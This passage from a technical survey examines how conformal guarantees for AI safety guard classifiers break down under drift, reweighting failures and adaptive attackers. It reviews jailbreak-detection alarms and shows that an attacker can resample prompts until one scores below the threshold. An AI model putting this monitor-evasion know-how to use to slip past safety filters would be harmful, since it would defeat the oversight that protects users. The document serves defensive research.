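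Near-copies can also end up in both the training and calibration data. Li's work on security agents, described below, avoids this by keeping identical prompts together when splitting the data.

#### Labels only for what the guard flagged

Many operators already have labelled harmful texts because reviewers look at what the guard flags. This set leaves out the harmful texts that scored below the current threshold.

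Suppose the current threshold misses 10% of harmful texts, and the operator calibrates a new one to miss at most 5% of the flagged texts that reviewers confirmed as harmful. The guard then misses about 14.5% of all harmful texts, the same as if labellers had overlooked a tenth of them. If the operator repeats this each month on newly flagged texts, the threshold rises every round. After ten rounds the guard misses about 46% of harmful texts, although the certified limit is 5% each time.

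Limits on false refusals have the same problem. Bista and colleagues note that emails are confirmed as legitimate when the system clears them automatically, an analyst reviews them or a customer vouches for them, and that each route yields a different selection of emails. Cleared emails have low scores, so calibrating on them alone sets the threshold too low, and the system flags more legitimate email than the limit allows. Bista and colleagues try to match the calibration set to the test set on visible features, such as the share of emails with full technical headers, but this corrects only for the features they match.

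A random sample of all traffic, including prompts the guard allowed, removes the bias but takes a lot of reviewing. In the first section's example, with λ at 0.7, the guard allows 9,415 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, so reviewers would read about 940 allowed prompts for each harmful one they found.

#### A new version of the guard or the model

A certificate covers only one fixed version of the scorer. Suppose an update halves every score. The ranking doesn't change, so the new guard separates harmful from harmless texts exactly as well as the old one. But if the threshold stays at 0.36, the guard now blocks only texts that used to score at least 0.72, and harmful texts that used to score between those values get through. An update that improves the ranking can also let more harmful texts through, so better benchmark results don't show that the certificate still holds.

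Bista and colleagues recommend training, validating, and freezing the scorer, then calibrating it on separate data before deployment. After any change to the scorer, they would collect a new calibration set and recompute the ranks. In principle, rescoring the old texts is enough if they still resemble the traffic and nobody used them to build or choose the update. A new set is safer because both conditions are hard to check, especially when another company runs the guard.

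For a guard that screens responses, exchangeability also depends on the chat model that writes them. A new version of the chat model writes different harmful replies, so old replies no longer represent new ones even if the guard stays the same.

#### A changed mix or definition of harm

An overall threshold depends on how common each kind of harm is. In the earlier example, the guard missed half of the extremist recruitment texts, which were 4% of harmful texts. If their share grows to 20%, the overall missed-harm rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, even though the guard still misses the same share of each kind. Calibrating a separate threshold for each category avoids this, as long as the texts within each category stay the same.

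*Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that answer only when confident enough, measures the effect of a change in the mix of requests to an automated assistant. In the certification data, 6.25% of requests were outside the assistant's scope. When that share rose to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%, and an exact correction for the new mix brought it back to 93.5%.

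The paper finds the problem worse when the correct labels change but the inputs don't, because the inputs then give no sign of it. A guard operator can cause this by rewriting the content policy. If the new policy classifies a previously acceptable joke as hate speech, the traffic looks the same but the calibration labels are out of date. The operator can prevent the failure by relabelling the calibration set under the new policy before changing the threshold.

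### How much damage a mismatch can do

Let P be the distribution of the harmful calibration texts and Q the distribution of harmful texts in deployment. The total variation distance ε between them is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. For example, ε is at most 3% if no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between P and Q.

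For a given threshold, "the text scores below λ" is one such event, so its probability under Q is at most its probability under P plus ε. Averaging over calibration sets gives

P( the guard misses a new harmful text ) ≤ α + ε.

Bista and colleagues state the same bound for legitimate emails. With a high-confidence guarantee, the missed-harm rate in deployment is at most α + ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. For a graded loss of at most B, the bound is α + Bε.

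The actual error rate can come close to the bound. If 3% of deployed harmful texts belong to a new kind that the guard always misses, and the guard misses 5% of the rest, the total is 7.85%, against a bound of 8%. In the recruitment example, the mix of categories moved by 16 percentage points, so the bound is 21%, while the actual rate was 12.5%. The same shift has a proportionally larger effect on stricter limits, because an ε of 1% can double the error rate under a 1% limit but raise it by only a fifth under a 5% limit.

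#### Calibration texts of different ages

The simple bound covers one calibration distribution and one deployment distribution. Barber and colleagues prove a more general result, for data points that may each have their own distribution and may depend on each other. For each calibration point i, they ask how much the joint distribution of the data would change if that point and the new one swapped places. The guarantee then weakens by at most

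( d_1 + … + d_n ) / (n + 1),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the data before and after swap i. If the points are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of point i and that of the new point. When all the calibration texts lie at the same distance ε, the loss is therefore up to about 2ε, twice as large as in the simple bound. That is the price of the weaker assumptions.

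The general form is useful when calibration texts differ in age. Suppose 400 of 500 independent texts are from last month, at a distance of 1% from current traffic, and the other 100 are a year old, at a distance of 20%. The result bounds the loss at 9.6 percentage points, and the year-old texts account for five sixths of that. Dropping them cuts the bound to about 2 points.

#### Distances between scores

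Two collections of text can look entirely different and still have similar scores. Barber and colleagues stress that their bound holds with the distance between the scores instead of the distance between the raw data, and that the score distance can be far smaller.

Even the total variation distance between scores can exaggerate the problem. If a guard's new version rounds its scores to three decimals, this distance can be close to 100%, because the old scores almost never fell exactly on the rounded values, yet almost no decision changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead bounds the loss by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap, at any single cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that score below it. A threshold guard acts only on whether a score is below a cut-off, so this distance accounts for every way the change can affect its decisions.

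### Why ε is rarely known

An operator who knew that ε was 2% could calibrate to a limit of 3% and guarantee 5%. But estimating ε requires labelled harmful texts from deployment, and an operator who has those can calibrate on them directly.

A modest sample would not settle the matter anyway. With 500 labelled harmful texts from live traffic, the 95% margin of error on the share scoring below each cut-off, taken over all cut-offs at once, is about 6 percentage points, which is more than the whole 5% limit. Comparing the texts themselves is even harder. Two samples of long prompts share almost no exact prompts whether or not they come from the same distribution, so the operator cannot detect a difference by counting matches.

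It is much easier to show that ε is large. If a classifier distinguishes equal numbers of calibration and live texts with accuracy a, then ε is at least 2a − 1. Bista and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize which public collection an email came from, and it was right 97.7% of the time. For two equally large collections, that accuracy would put ε above 95%, and a certified limit of 1% would loosen to about 96%. The operator would learn that the texts differ, but not whether the difference affects the scores.

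Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a permutation test that works directly on the scores. The operator computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two batches, shuffles the scores between the batches many times, and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the original. If this happens rarely, that is evidence that the batches aren't exchangeable. Failing to find such evidence doesn't show that ε is small, because a test with few scores may miss a real difference.

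Neither method guarantees anything about next month's traffic. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless when very large, and recommend their method where there is prior reason to expect small deviations from exchangeability. For a content filter, that reason would have to come from knowledge of the traffic.

### Measured failures

#### Email from another source

Bista and colleagues calibrated their email filter on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another. One collection contained emails from the company Enron with body text only, and the other contained emails from the SpamAssassin project with full technical headers. The target was to flag at most 1% of legitimate email.

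| Scorer | Test emails | Flagged, calibrated on the same source | Flagged, calibrated on the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin (801) | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin (801) | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron (3,110) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin (801) | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Enron (3,110) | 0.1% | 1.7% |

BERT's 2.1% is 17 of 801 emails. If the true rate were 1%, BERT would flag 17 or more emails in a test set of that size only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 1.1% with matched sources is 9 emails, and a 1% rate would give about 8, so the difference is well within chance.

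GPT-4o's scores take only ten values, which probably explains its results. Changing the calibration source either leaves the threshold unchanged or moves it by a whole step. Calibrating on Enron gave the stricter threshold, and calibrating on SpamAssassin gave the looser one, which flags 1.7% of Enron emails. Claude's scores were almost as coarse, and both sources apparently gave the same threshold.

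These error rates are at most about twice the target, although the two collections are easy to tell apart. They cover only false alarms on legitimate email. Harmful texts may well vary more between sources, and the study did not test a limit on how many of them are missed.

#### Network traffic from another dataset

A much larger failure appears in work on security software. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) trained six open language models to sort network traffic records into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. Li then used conformal prediction to give each record a set of possible labels, with a 10% limit on errors. On data from the same source, a two-stage version of the system had an average error rate of 7.3%.

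Li then ran each model on the other of the two datasets without changing the model or its threshold. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, the prediction set contained the correct label for none of the 2,000 test records. Wrong answers don't fully explain this, because two of the models still ranked the correct label first for 77% to 78% of records in one direction. In other cases, accuracy was as low as 0.6%.

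The difference came from the threshold a label's probability had to meet to enter the set. That threshold was high because the models had been extremely confident on their training data. For one 32-billion-parameter model it was 98.8%, but on the other dataset the correct label's probability never exceeded 86.6%. Depending on the combination, 95.7% to 100% of the sets were empty. Empty sets should be rare when data are exchangeable, so an operator could have noticed the failure immediately, without any labels.

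A guard with one threshold gives no such warning, because it can only allow or block and has no empty set. If an unfamiliar kind of harmful prompt lowers the guard's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 and λ is 0.9, the guard lets the prompt through as it would a harmless one. An operator who tracks the whole distribution of scores may still notice a change, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that reweighting after such a change is detected often fails to restore the guarantee.

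Li's experiment is an extreme case. The models were fine-tuned on one dataset until they made every prediction with near certainty, and network records are more uniform than human prompts. The experiment shows how far coverage can fall, but it gives little indication of the drop to expect for a content guard.

#### Claims from another model

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress-tested systems in which language models answer questions from reference documents. A filter splits each answer into claims, scores them and deletes those below a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that all the remaining claims are true in, say, 90% of answers.

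In the first test, they calibrated on 50 human-annotated examples from GPT-4 and applied the filter to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was significant on mathematics problems. With only 50 calibration examples, chance could have affected the result, but the comparison calibration set, taken from the same model as the test answers, also had 50 queries. Some scorers seemed to withstand the change of model, but they did so by deleting many true claims as well, and their advantage didn't carry over to other models.

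The second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods written by another model. The share of fully true answers fell sharply as more claims were replaced. Chen and colleagues then put falsehoods into the calibration set too. With 25% in the test answers, 10% in the calibration set was too little for the filter to reach its target, but a larger share was enough. The filter then deleted every claim in many more answers, and the measure counts an empty answer as true.

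For a guard on model responses, the first test corresponds to changing the chat model without recalibrating. The third corresponds to preparing for a kind of harm before it appears. That can work if the operator correctly guesses both its form and its frequency, but it increases false refusals.

### Failures that better data cannot prevent

Careful data collection can address most of the mismatches present at calibration. A random sample of real traffic, with one prompt per user or template, current labels, and scores from the deployed version of the guard, avoids the problems caused by benchmarks, repeated templates, selective review and outdated scorers. The resulting certificate applies to the traffic that was sampled.

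Traffic keeps changing after that day. A new kind of harmful request that spreads in March can't appear in a February sample of any size. More labels tighten the bound for February but don't reduce ε.

The guard also changes the traffic it receives. Some users whose prompts it blocks will reword them, and others will leave. People trying to get past the guard will look for prompts that score below λ, so the shift they cause is not random. Even without them, moving the threshold changes which prompts users send next, so a sample collected under the old threshold is slightly out of date as soon as the new one goes live.

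## Repairing a guarantee when traffic drifts

An operator whose traffic has changed can always label a fresh sample and calibrate again. That restores the certificate for the traffic in the sample, but it takes as much labelling as the first calibration. Researchers have looked for repairs that need less labelling. One reweights the old labels to match the new traffic, and another adjusts the threshold after each mistake. Alarms only warn the operator that the traffic no longer matches the calibration set.

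### Reweighting the old calibration set

Suppose an operator calibrates on 500 harmful texts, 400 in English and 100 in French, but half of harmful traffic is now French. With a 5% limit on missed harmful texts, the conformal threshold misses 24 calibration texts. If 14 of those are French, the guard misses 14% of French and 2.5% of English harmful texts, or 8.25% of harmful texts in the new mix.

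Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change by giving each text a weight:

w(x) = (density of x among new harmful texts) / (density of x among old harmful texts).

In the example, an English text has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a French one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the terms used here, the operator picks the highest λ for which

( weight of calibration texts scoring below λ + w(x_new) ) / ( weight of all calibration texts + w(x_new) ) ≤ α,

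and flags the new text if no λ qualifies. When all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary conformal threshold. For a new French text, the missed calibration texts can have a total weight of at most 22.6. That allows, for instance, 8 French and 4 English misses instead of 14 and 10.

The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we know the n + 1 texts but not which one came last, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, that probability is proportional to the text's weight, so each French text is four times as likely to be the new one as each English text. The chance that the new text is among the low scorers is then their share of the total weight rather than their share of the count. The operator doesn't know where the new text ranks, so the formula counts its whole weight as a miss.

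Since w(x_new) appears in the formula, each text gets its own threshold. In the example, the rule flags any text with a weight above about 26, whatever its score, because the calibration set has too little data on texts of that kind.

The weights depend on the density of harmful texts in the new traffic, where the operator has no labels. Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but any given text is as likely to be harmful as before. The new-to-old density ratio among harmful texts is then the ratio among all texts times a constant, which cancels in the formula, so the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled old and new texts. The assumption fails if the operator rewrites the content policy. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of attack that never appeared in the calibration data, because there are no old texts to give more weight to.

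Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method for label shift, where the mix of labels changes but the texts within each label do not. An operator who knows that extremist recruitment has grown from 4% to 20% of harmful traffic could weight the calibration texts by category.

#### What reweighting costs

Reweighting makes some calibration texts count for more than others, so the set behaves like a smaller one. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the resulting loss of reliability, meaning more variable error rates, and cites a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size. The rule divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. In the example this gives 320, more than a third below the original 500 texts.

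Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows how to get a high-confidence version by running the weighted rule at a stricter level. The size of this adjustment depends on how much the weights vary overall and on their average over the α share of new traffic where they are largest. A few texts with extreme weights therefore do less harm than they would if the adjustment depended on the single largest weight.

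These results assume that the operator knows the weights exactly. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls this the method's key assumption and adopts it too. In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a text probability p of being new, the text's estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

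### Weights that collapsed on three of four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a 2026 study by Jun Wen Leong, tested conformal adaptation on four guard models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters, while Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion and Google's ShieldGemma has 9 billion. For each prompt, a conformal layer produced a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. If the set held both labels or neither, the system abstained.

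The study estimated the weights by training a logistic regression on embeddings to distinguish the calibration prompts from the new ones. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent a text, and these had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. The study kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 for stability.

The table shows two of the shifts. In one, jailbreak prompts from public collections replaced ordinary harmless prompts. In the other, the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests. "Lost" is the fall, in percentage points, in coverage (the share of prompts whose prediction set contains the right label), and "regained" is how many of those points reweighting recovered. The last figure in each cell is the effective size of the 300-prompt calibration set.

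| Classifier | Jailbreaks: lost / regained / effective size | Paraphrases: lost / regained / effective size |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 / 88 | 51.5 / 39.0 / 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 / 300 | 51.5 / 0.5 / 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 / 300 | 71.5 / 1.5 / 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 / 300 | 72.5 / 0.5 / 300 |

The effective size was 300 out of 300 only because every calibration prompt received the same weight, so reweighting left the calibration set unchanged. With so many dimensions and so few prompts, the logistic regression separated old from new perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a probability near zero of being new, so every weight fell to the floor of 0.1. The small gains came at least partly from a quirk of the code, which fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, ten times that of each calibration prompt.

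An operator could easily overlook this failure, since the procedure still returns a threshold and the usual diagnostic looks excellent. Leong ran a control on Text-Moderation in which both groups came from the same source. The regression separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out prompts. Testing the regression on held-out prompts therefore shows whether it has found a real difference. This test would not reveal a collapse caused by two groups that really are easy to separate.

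Leong's remedy was to compress the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. The repair is also fragile because Llama Guard's effective sample size was only 19.6, so a handful of the 300 prompts determined its threshold.

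#### Reasons for caution

Leong calls the method a heuristic without a guarantee and gives several reasons to distrust the gains. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the label changed along with the text, and the experiment did not isolate the covariate shift that the theorem covers. The study tested the compressed version only on the jailbreak shift, which was an artificial switch between collections rather than a real change over time. In a sample of the paraphrases, 14–20% were refusals by the paraphrasing model.

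The study also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so a system can reach 90% coverage by abstaining on nearly everything. The 33 points may therefore have come partly from extra abstentions, which would mean more work for reviewers.

### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up on describing the shift. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working error level α_t and changes it after each labelled example:

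α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

For a guard with a limit α on missed harm, t counts harmful texts, and err_t is 1 if the guard missed text t and 0 if it caught it. The guard uses the conformal threshold for the current α_t, and γ is the step size for updating α_t. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.475 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.025. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches. If the threshold for a 5% limit now misses 12% of harmful texts, some stricter level probably gives a true miss rate of 5%, and the updates are meant to move α_t toward that level.

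The long-run guarantee needs only a little algebra. Adding up the updates for the first T harmful texts gives

(share missed) − α = ( α_1 − α_{T+1} ) / ( γT ).

If α_t falls below zero, the guard flags everything and misses nothing, so α_t can only rise. It therefore never falls below −γ, and the share of harmful texts missed exceeds α by at most (α_1 + γ)/(γT). With the numbers above, the excess is at most 1.1 points after 1,000 harmful texts. The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of texts, including one designed by an opponent to cause trouble.

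#### The labels it needs

The update requires the operator to know about misses, so someone has to label content that the guard let through. If reviewers label only flagged texts, the recorded miss rate stays at zero, and each update raises the working level until the guard flags nothing. Late labels are a milder problem because they only make the threshold lag behind changes in the traffic.

#### Runs of misses

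The guarantee limits only the average miss rate, so misses can come in clusters. Suppose a guard with 500 calibration texts catches 1,000 easy harmful texts in a row. With γ = 0.005, α_t climbs from 5% to 30%. If a new kind of attack then appears that scores below almost all calibration texts, the guard can miss 63 in a row before it starts flagging everything. By then it has missed 5.9% of all harmful texts, including every one of the new kind.

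A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the threshold jump. With γ = 0.05, two misses in a row take α_t from 5% to −4.5%. The guard then flags everything until it has caught 19 more harmful texts. If 1% of traffic is harmful, that takes about 1,900 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Gibbs and Candès's theory suggests a step size proportional to how fast the best working level changes, which the operator doesn't know in advance. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), points out that much of the earlier theory compares scores with a fixed reference distribution. It argues that recent data should replace that reference under drift, and that keeping it makes the best level swing widely.

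#### How it holds its rate under attack

Suppose every harmful prompt now scores below the lowest calibration score and below nearly all harmless prompts, so the guard can catch them only by flagging everything. The updates then settle into a cycle in which the guard flags everything for 19 harmful prompts, loosens slightly, misses one and tightens again. The guard meets the 5% limit exactly but blocks nearly all harmless users 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit false refusals, so the operator has to monitor those separately.

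### Learning from a few labels

A large service cannot label everything it lets through. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either decides a case itself or sends it to a person, and that receives the correct label only when a person decides. The paper mentions safety monitoring of language models as an example, with a cheap monitor that passes some inputs to a person or a stronger model.

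Their algorithm, OCPQ, works with a fixed list of candidate thresholds:

1. On each round, it asks for the label with a small probability ε, whatever the input looks like.
2. A label shows how every candidate would have done on that input. A candidate earns nothing if its set of possible labels leaves out the right one, and otherwise earns more the tighter it is.
3. The algorithm scales up what it learns by 1/ε, so that the few labelled rounds stand in for all the others.
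4. On the remaining rounds, it picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimated earnings so far.

The random choice in step 1 prevents the bias that comes from labelling only flagged texts. Skalse and colleagues prove that asking about suspicious inputs more often, as a way to save labels, cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

For T rounds and a list of M thresholds, the best query rate is T^(−1/3), and the expected coverage is at least

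β − ( 2√(ln M) + 1 ) / T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that the operator chooses. Rounds that go to a person count as failures in this figure. With a million prompts and 32 thresholds, the operator labels 1% of them, or 10,000, and the shortfall is 4.7 percentage points. With the 6,404 prompts of the test described next, the shortfall is 25 points, so β = 0.9 guarantees only about 65%.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts in plain and adversarial wording. A small classifier, trained only on the plain prompts, sorted each prompt into "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on plain prompts and 59.1% on adversarial ones. OCPQ's coverage stayed above the theoretical bound on both, but the adversarial prompts required larger label sets. At β = 0.75, with 64 thresholds to choose from, coverage on adversarial prompts was 72.1% and the average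 set contained 2.99 labels. A guard can't act on a set that contains both "safe" and a kind of risk, so many of these prompts would need another decision. The coverage figure also averages over safe and risky prompts, so it does not limit the missed-harm rate.

Skalse and colleagues compared OCPQ, which received about 5% of the labels, with adaptive conformal inference, which received the label after every prediction. For similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets, as expected, but they describe the difference as surprisingly small. For an operator with a limited reviewing budget, this is the most encouraging result on online updating so far.

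The proof assumes that the whole sequence of prompts is fixed before the algorithm starts. Whoever chooses the sequence may know the classifier and the algorithm, but can't react to what the system does.

#### Feedback from users

User ratings are another source of labels. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses thumbs up or down ratings to adjust the confidence threshold at which a language model answers a question or declines. When the model answers, every lower threshold would have led to the same answer, so one rating counts for all of them. The share of wrong answers among those given exceeds its target by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. This holds even if an opponent chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier responses.

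The method was tested on question answering and would transfer badly to a guard, because someone who asks for instructions to make a weapon and receives them has no reason to complain. The bound also limits only the share of released answers that are bad, not the missed-harm rate.

### Hostile orderings

In some settings, a guarantee on the long-run average is not enough. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract caps errors at 5% of released answers at all times, so a cluster of early failures breaks the contract whatever happens later. The paper's method, CSA, runs an e-process for each candidate threshold to measure the evidence that the threshold is safe, and releases answers only under thresholds with strong enough evidence.

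The experiment compared ten methods on 16 adversarial orderings of test questions, 12 using medical exam questions and 4 using school mathematics. Each ordering was based on the model's confidence and was run ten times. An automatic check marked each answer right or wrong. The table shows how often the running share of wrong answers among released answers exceeded its limit.

| Method | Orderings with a violation (of 16) | Runs with a violation (of 160) | Orderings where it released nothing | Average final error |
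|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 36 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Learn-then-test | 4 | 40 | 10 | 6.8% |
| Reweighted calibration data (NEX-Conf) | 12 | 99 | 0 | 11.0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 135 | 0 | 13.7% |
| No filter | 16 | 160 | 0 | 25.3% |

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the running limit in 15 of 16 orderings, but it doesn't guarantee a running limit. It also bounds errors as a share of all rounds, while the test counted errors as a share of released answers. Still, the result shows that a valid long-run guarantee can be far from what an operator might think it means.

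CSA never broke the limit, but in 9 of the 16 orderings it released nothing. A guard that did the same would block all traffic. Khosravi and Huo claim in their abstract that in every test CSA met the limit without refusing everything, but their own results for the hostile orderings contradict this. The guarantee also assumes that the error rate falls steadily as confidence rises and that the set of safe thresholds drifts only slowly, and it allows a margin above the limit that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The study did not test guard models, and its automatic check provided exact labels, which a content filter rarely has.

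### Alarms for a change in scores

An operator without labels can still watch the guard's scores. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 scores with the first 100, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and choosing a value that the distance rarely exceeded.

The test covered the same four classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 800 runs in total. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The alarm sounded in every run. In 86.8% of runs, it sounded only after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the shift. For paraphrases, it took about 28 to 35 prompts with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, so one alarm setting won't suit every classifier.

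These delays are short because the test made the change easy to detect. The traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores would have jumped even if the guard were working perfectly. According to the study, the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a fall in accuracy.

False alarms are also frequent for a busy service. Between 2% and 9.5% of the 500-prompt control streams set off the alarm, depending on the classifier. At 10,000 prompts a day, the best classifier would raise roughly one false alarm every two or three days, and the worst would raise about two a day. When Leong mixed harmless traffic from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The operator therefore needs to set the alarm level on traffic as varied as the service's real traffic.

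Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation, the alarm caught a shift 80% of the time only when at least 20% of traffic changed. Methods that add up small deviations over time detected a change in 4% of traffic, but took about 930 prompts. That is still not sensitive enough if only 1% of traffic is harmful, because every harmful prompt could change in kind while 99% of the scores looked the same. An alarm for new kinds of harm has to monitor the harmful prompts separately.

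### Persist-3, an alarm for unknown jailbreaks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, do this for jailbreaks. They take a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known attack method could have produced it. They call an attack method applied to a particular model a source. A general change detector would also raise the alarm when attackers switch from one known method to another, which the guard's designers have already prepared for. Their detector, Persist-3, should react only to unknown sources. It works as follows:

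1. The model under attack reads each prompt, and Persist-3 takes its internal representation, compressed to at most 32 dimensions.
2. For each known source, it measures how far the prompt lies from that source's typical prompts and turns the distance into a conformal p-value, using calibration prompts from that source.
3. It converts each p-value to −log p, so that 0.01 becomes 4.6, and averages this over the last ten prompts for each source.
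4. It takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
5. It raises the alarm when this smallest average stays above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

Prompts from a known source fit that source well, with an average of about 1 in step 3, even though they fit all the others badly. The smallest average is large only if the recent prompts fit no known source well. The threshold τ is the lowest value that keeps false alarms under set caps, calculated from known sources alone.

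Each decision uses only the last 12 prompts. If an attacker switches source, prompts from the old source stop affecting decisions after 12 new prompts, but until then a window containing prompts from two known sources can cause a false alarm. Qian and colleagues compare this approach with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

#### How many unknown sources it detects

The experiments used eleven attack methods against four open models. In each of 330 configurations, one source was treated as unknown, and streams of 1,000 prompts switched to it halfway through. Persist-3 detected the unknown source in 45.8% of streams, and SR-DKW in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When the stream switched between two known sources, Persist-3 raised false alarms in 0.6% of streams and SR-DKW in 0.3%.

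Persist-3 therefore gave no valid alarm in more than half of the streams, even though it had 500 prompts from the new source. Much of this is due to its short memory, which gives weak but steady evidence too little time to add up. When Qian and colleagues limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%.

New attacks are also harder to detect when they resemble known ones. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the margin by which the best-fitting known source failed to explain the new prompts. According to the paper's theory, halving that margin requires a window four times as long. Such attacks may be less dangerous if the guard also catches them, but the alarm does not check whether it does.

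#### What it adds to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues then added the alarm to two existing jailbreak defences, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream to stricter review. They replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B, 1,729 of which had originally succeeded.

| System | Successful attacks stopped | Extra prompts sent to review | Attacks stopped per 100 extra reviews |
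|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – | – |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

Even assuming that review always stops an attack, more than half of the successful attacks got through, and over 90% of the extra reviews went to prompts that would have done no harm. On streams that only switched between known sources, the alarms added at most 1.7 percentage points to the share of prompts sent to review.

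The main obstacle to using Persist-3 is that its streams contained only attack prompts, from one source at a time. Real traffic mixes attacks from many people with far more ordinary prompts, so the operator would first have to pick out the attacks. The guard could do this for the attacks it flags, but it would miss the unknown attacks that matter most.

When the alarm sounds, the operator learns that the certificate no longer covers the incoming prompts, but not how many harmful ones the guard now misses. Qian and colleagues mention that the operator could add a detected source to the known ones. This would prevent further alarms about that source, but the guard would still miss as many of its attacks. For a new certificate, the operator needs labelled harmful prompts from the new source, at least 45 for a 5% limit with δ = 0.1. Until those labels arrive, the operator can send the affected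 traffic to reviewers or lower the threshold by guesswork.

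## Attackers who adapt to the guard

Most drift is unrelated to the guard, but an attacker looks for harmful texts that score below λ and can start after the threshold is deployed. Recalibrating on a fresh sample of last month's harmful prompts does not help against this, because the attacker adapts to the new threshold.

### Where the rank argument fails

If an attacker can only send prompts, the scorer stays frozen and the calibration labels stay correct, but the other two premises of a missed-harm certificate fail. The attacker picks the new harmful text after seeing what the guard lets through, so it is no longer exchangeable with the calibration texts. The attacker can also keep trying, while the certificate covers only one decision about one new text.

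In the earlier example with three harmful calibration texts and λ set to their lowest score, a fourth text from the same source gets through with probability 1/4. Suppose an attacker draws texts from that source, sends them one after another and keeps the first that gets through. That text always scores below all three calibration texts, so its rank is no longer random, even though every text the attacker drew came from the same distribution as the calibration texts.

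The bound for shifted traffic, α + ε, still holds but becomes useless. If the attacker always sends the same text, the attacker's distribution puts all its probability on that text, so ε is close to 100%. A high-confidence guarantee doesn't help, because δ only covers the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

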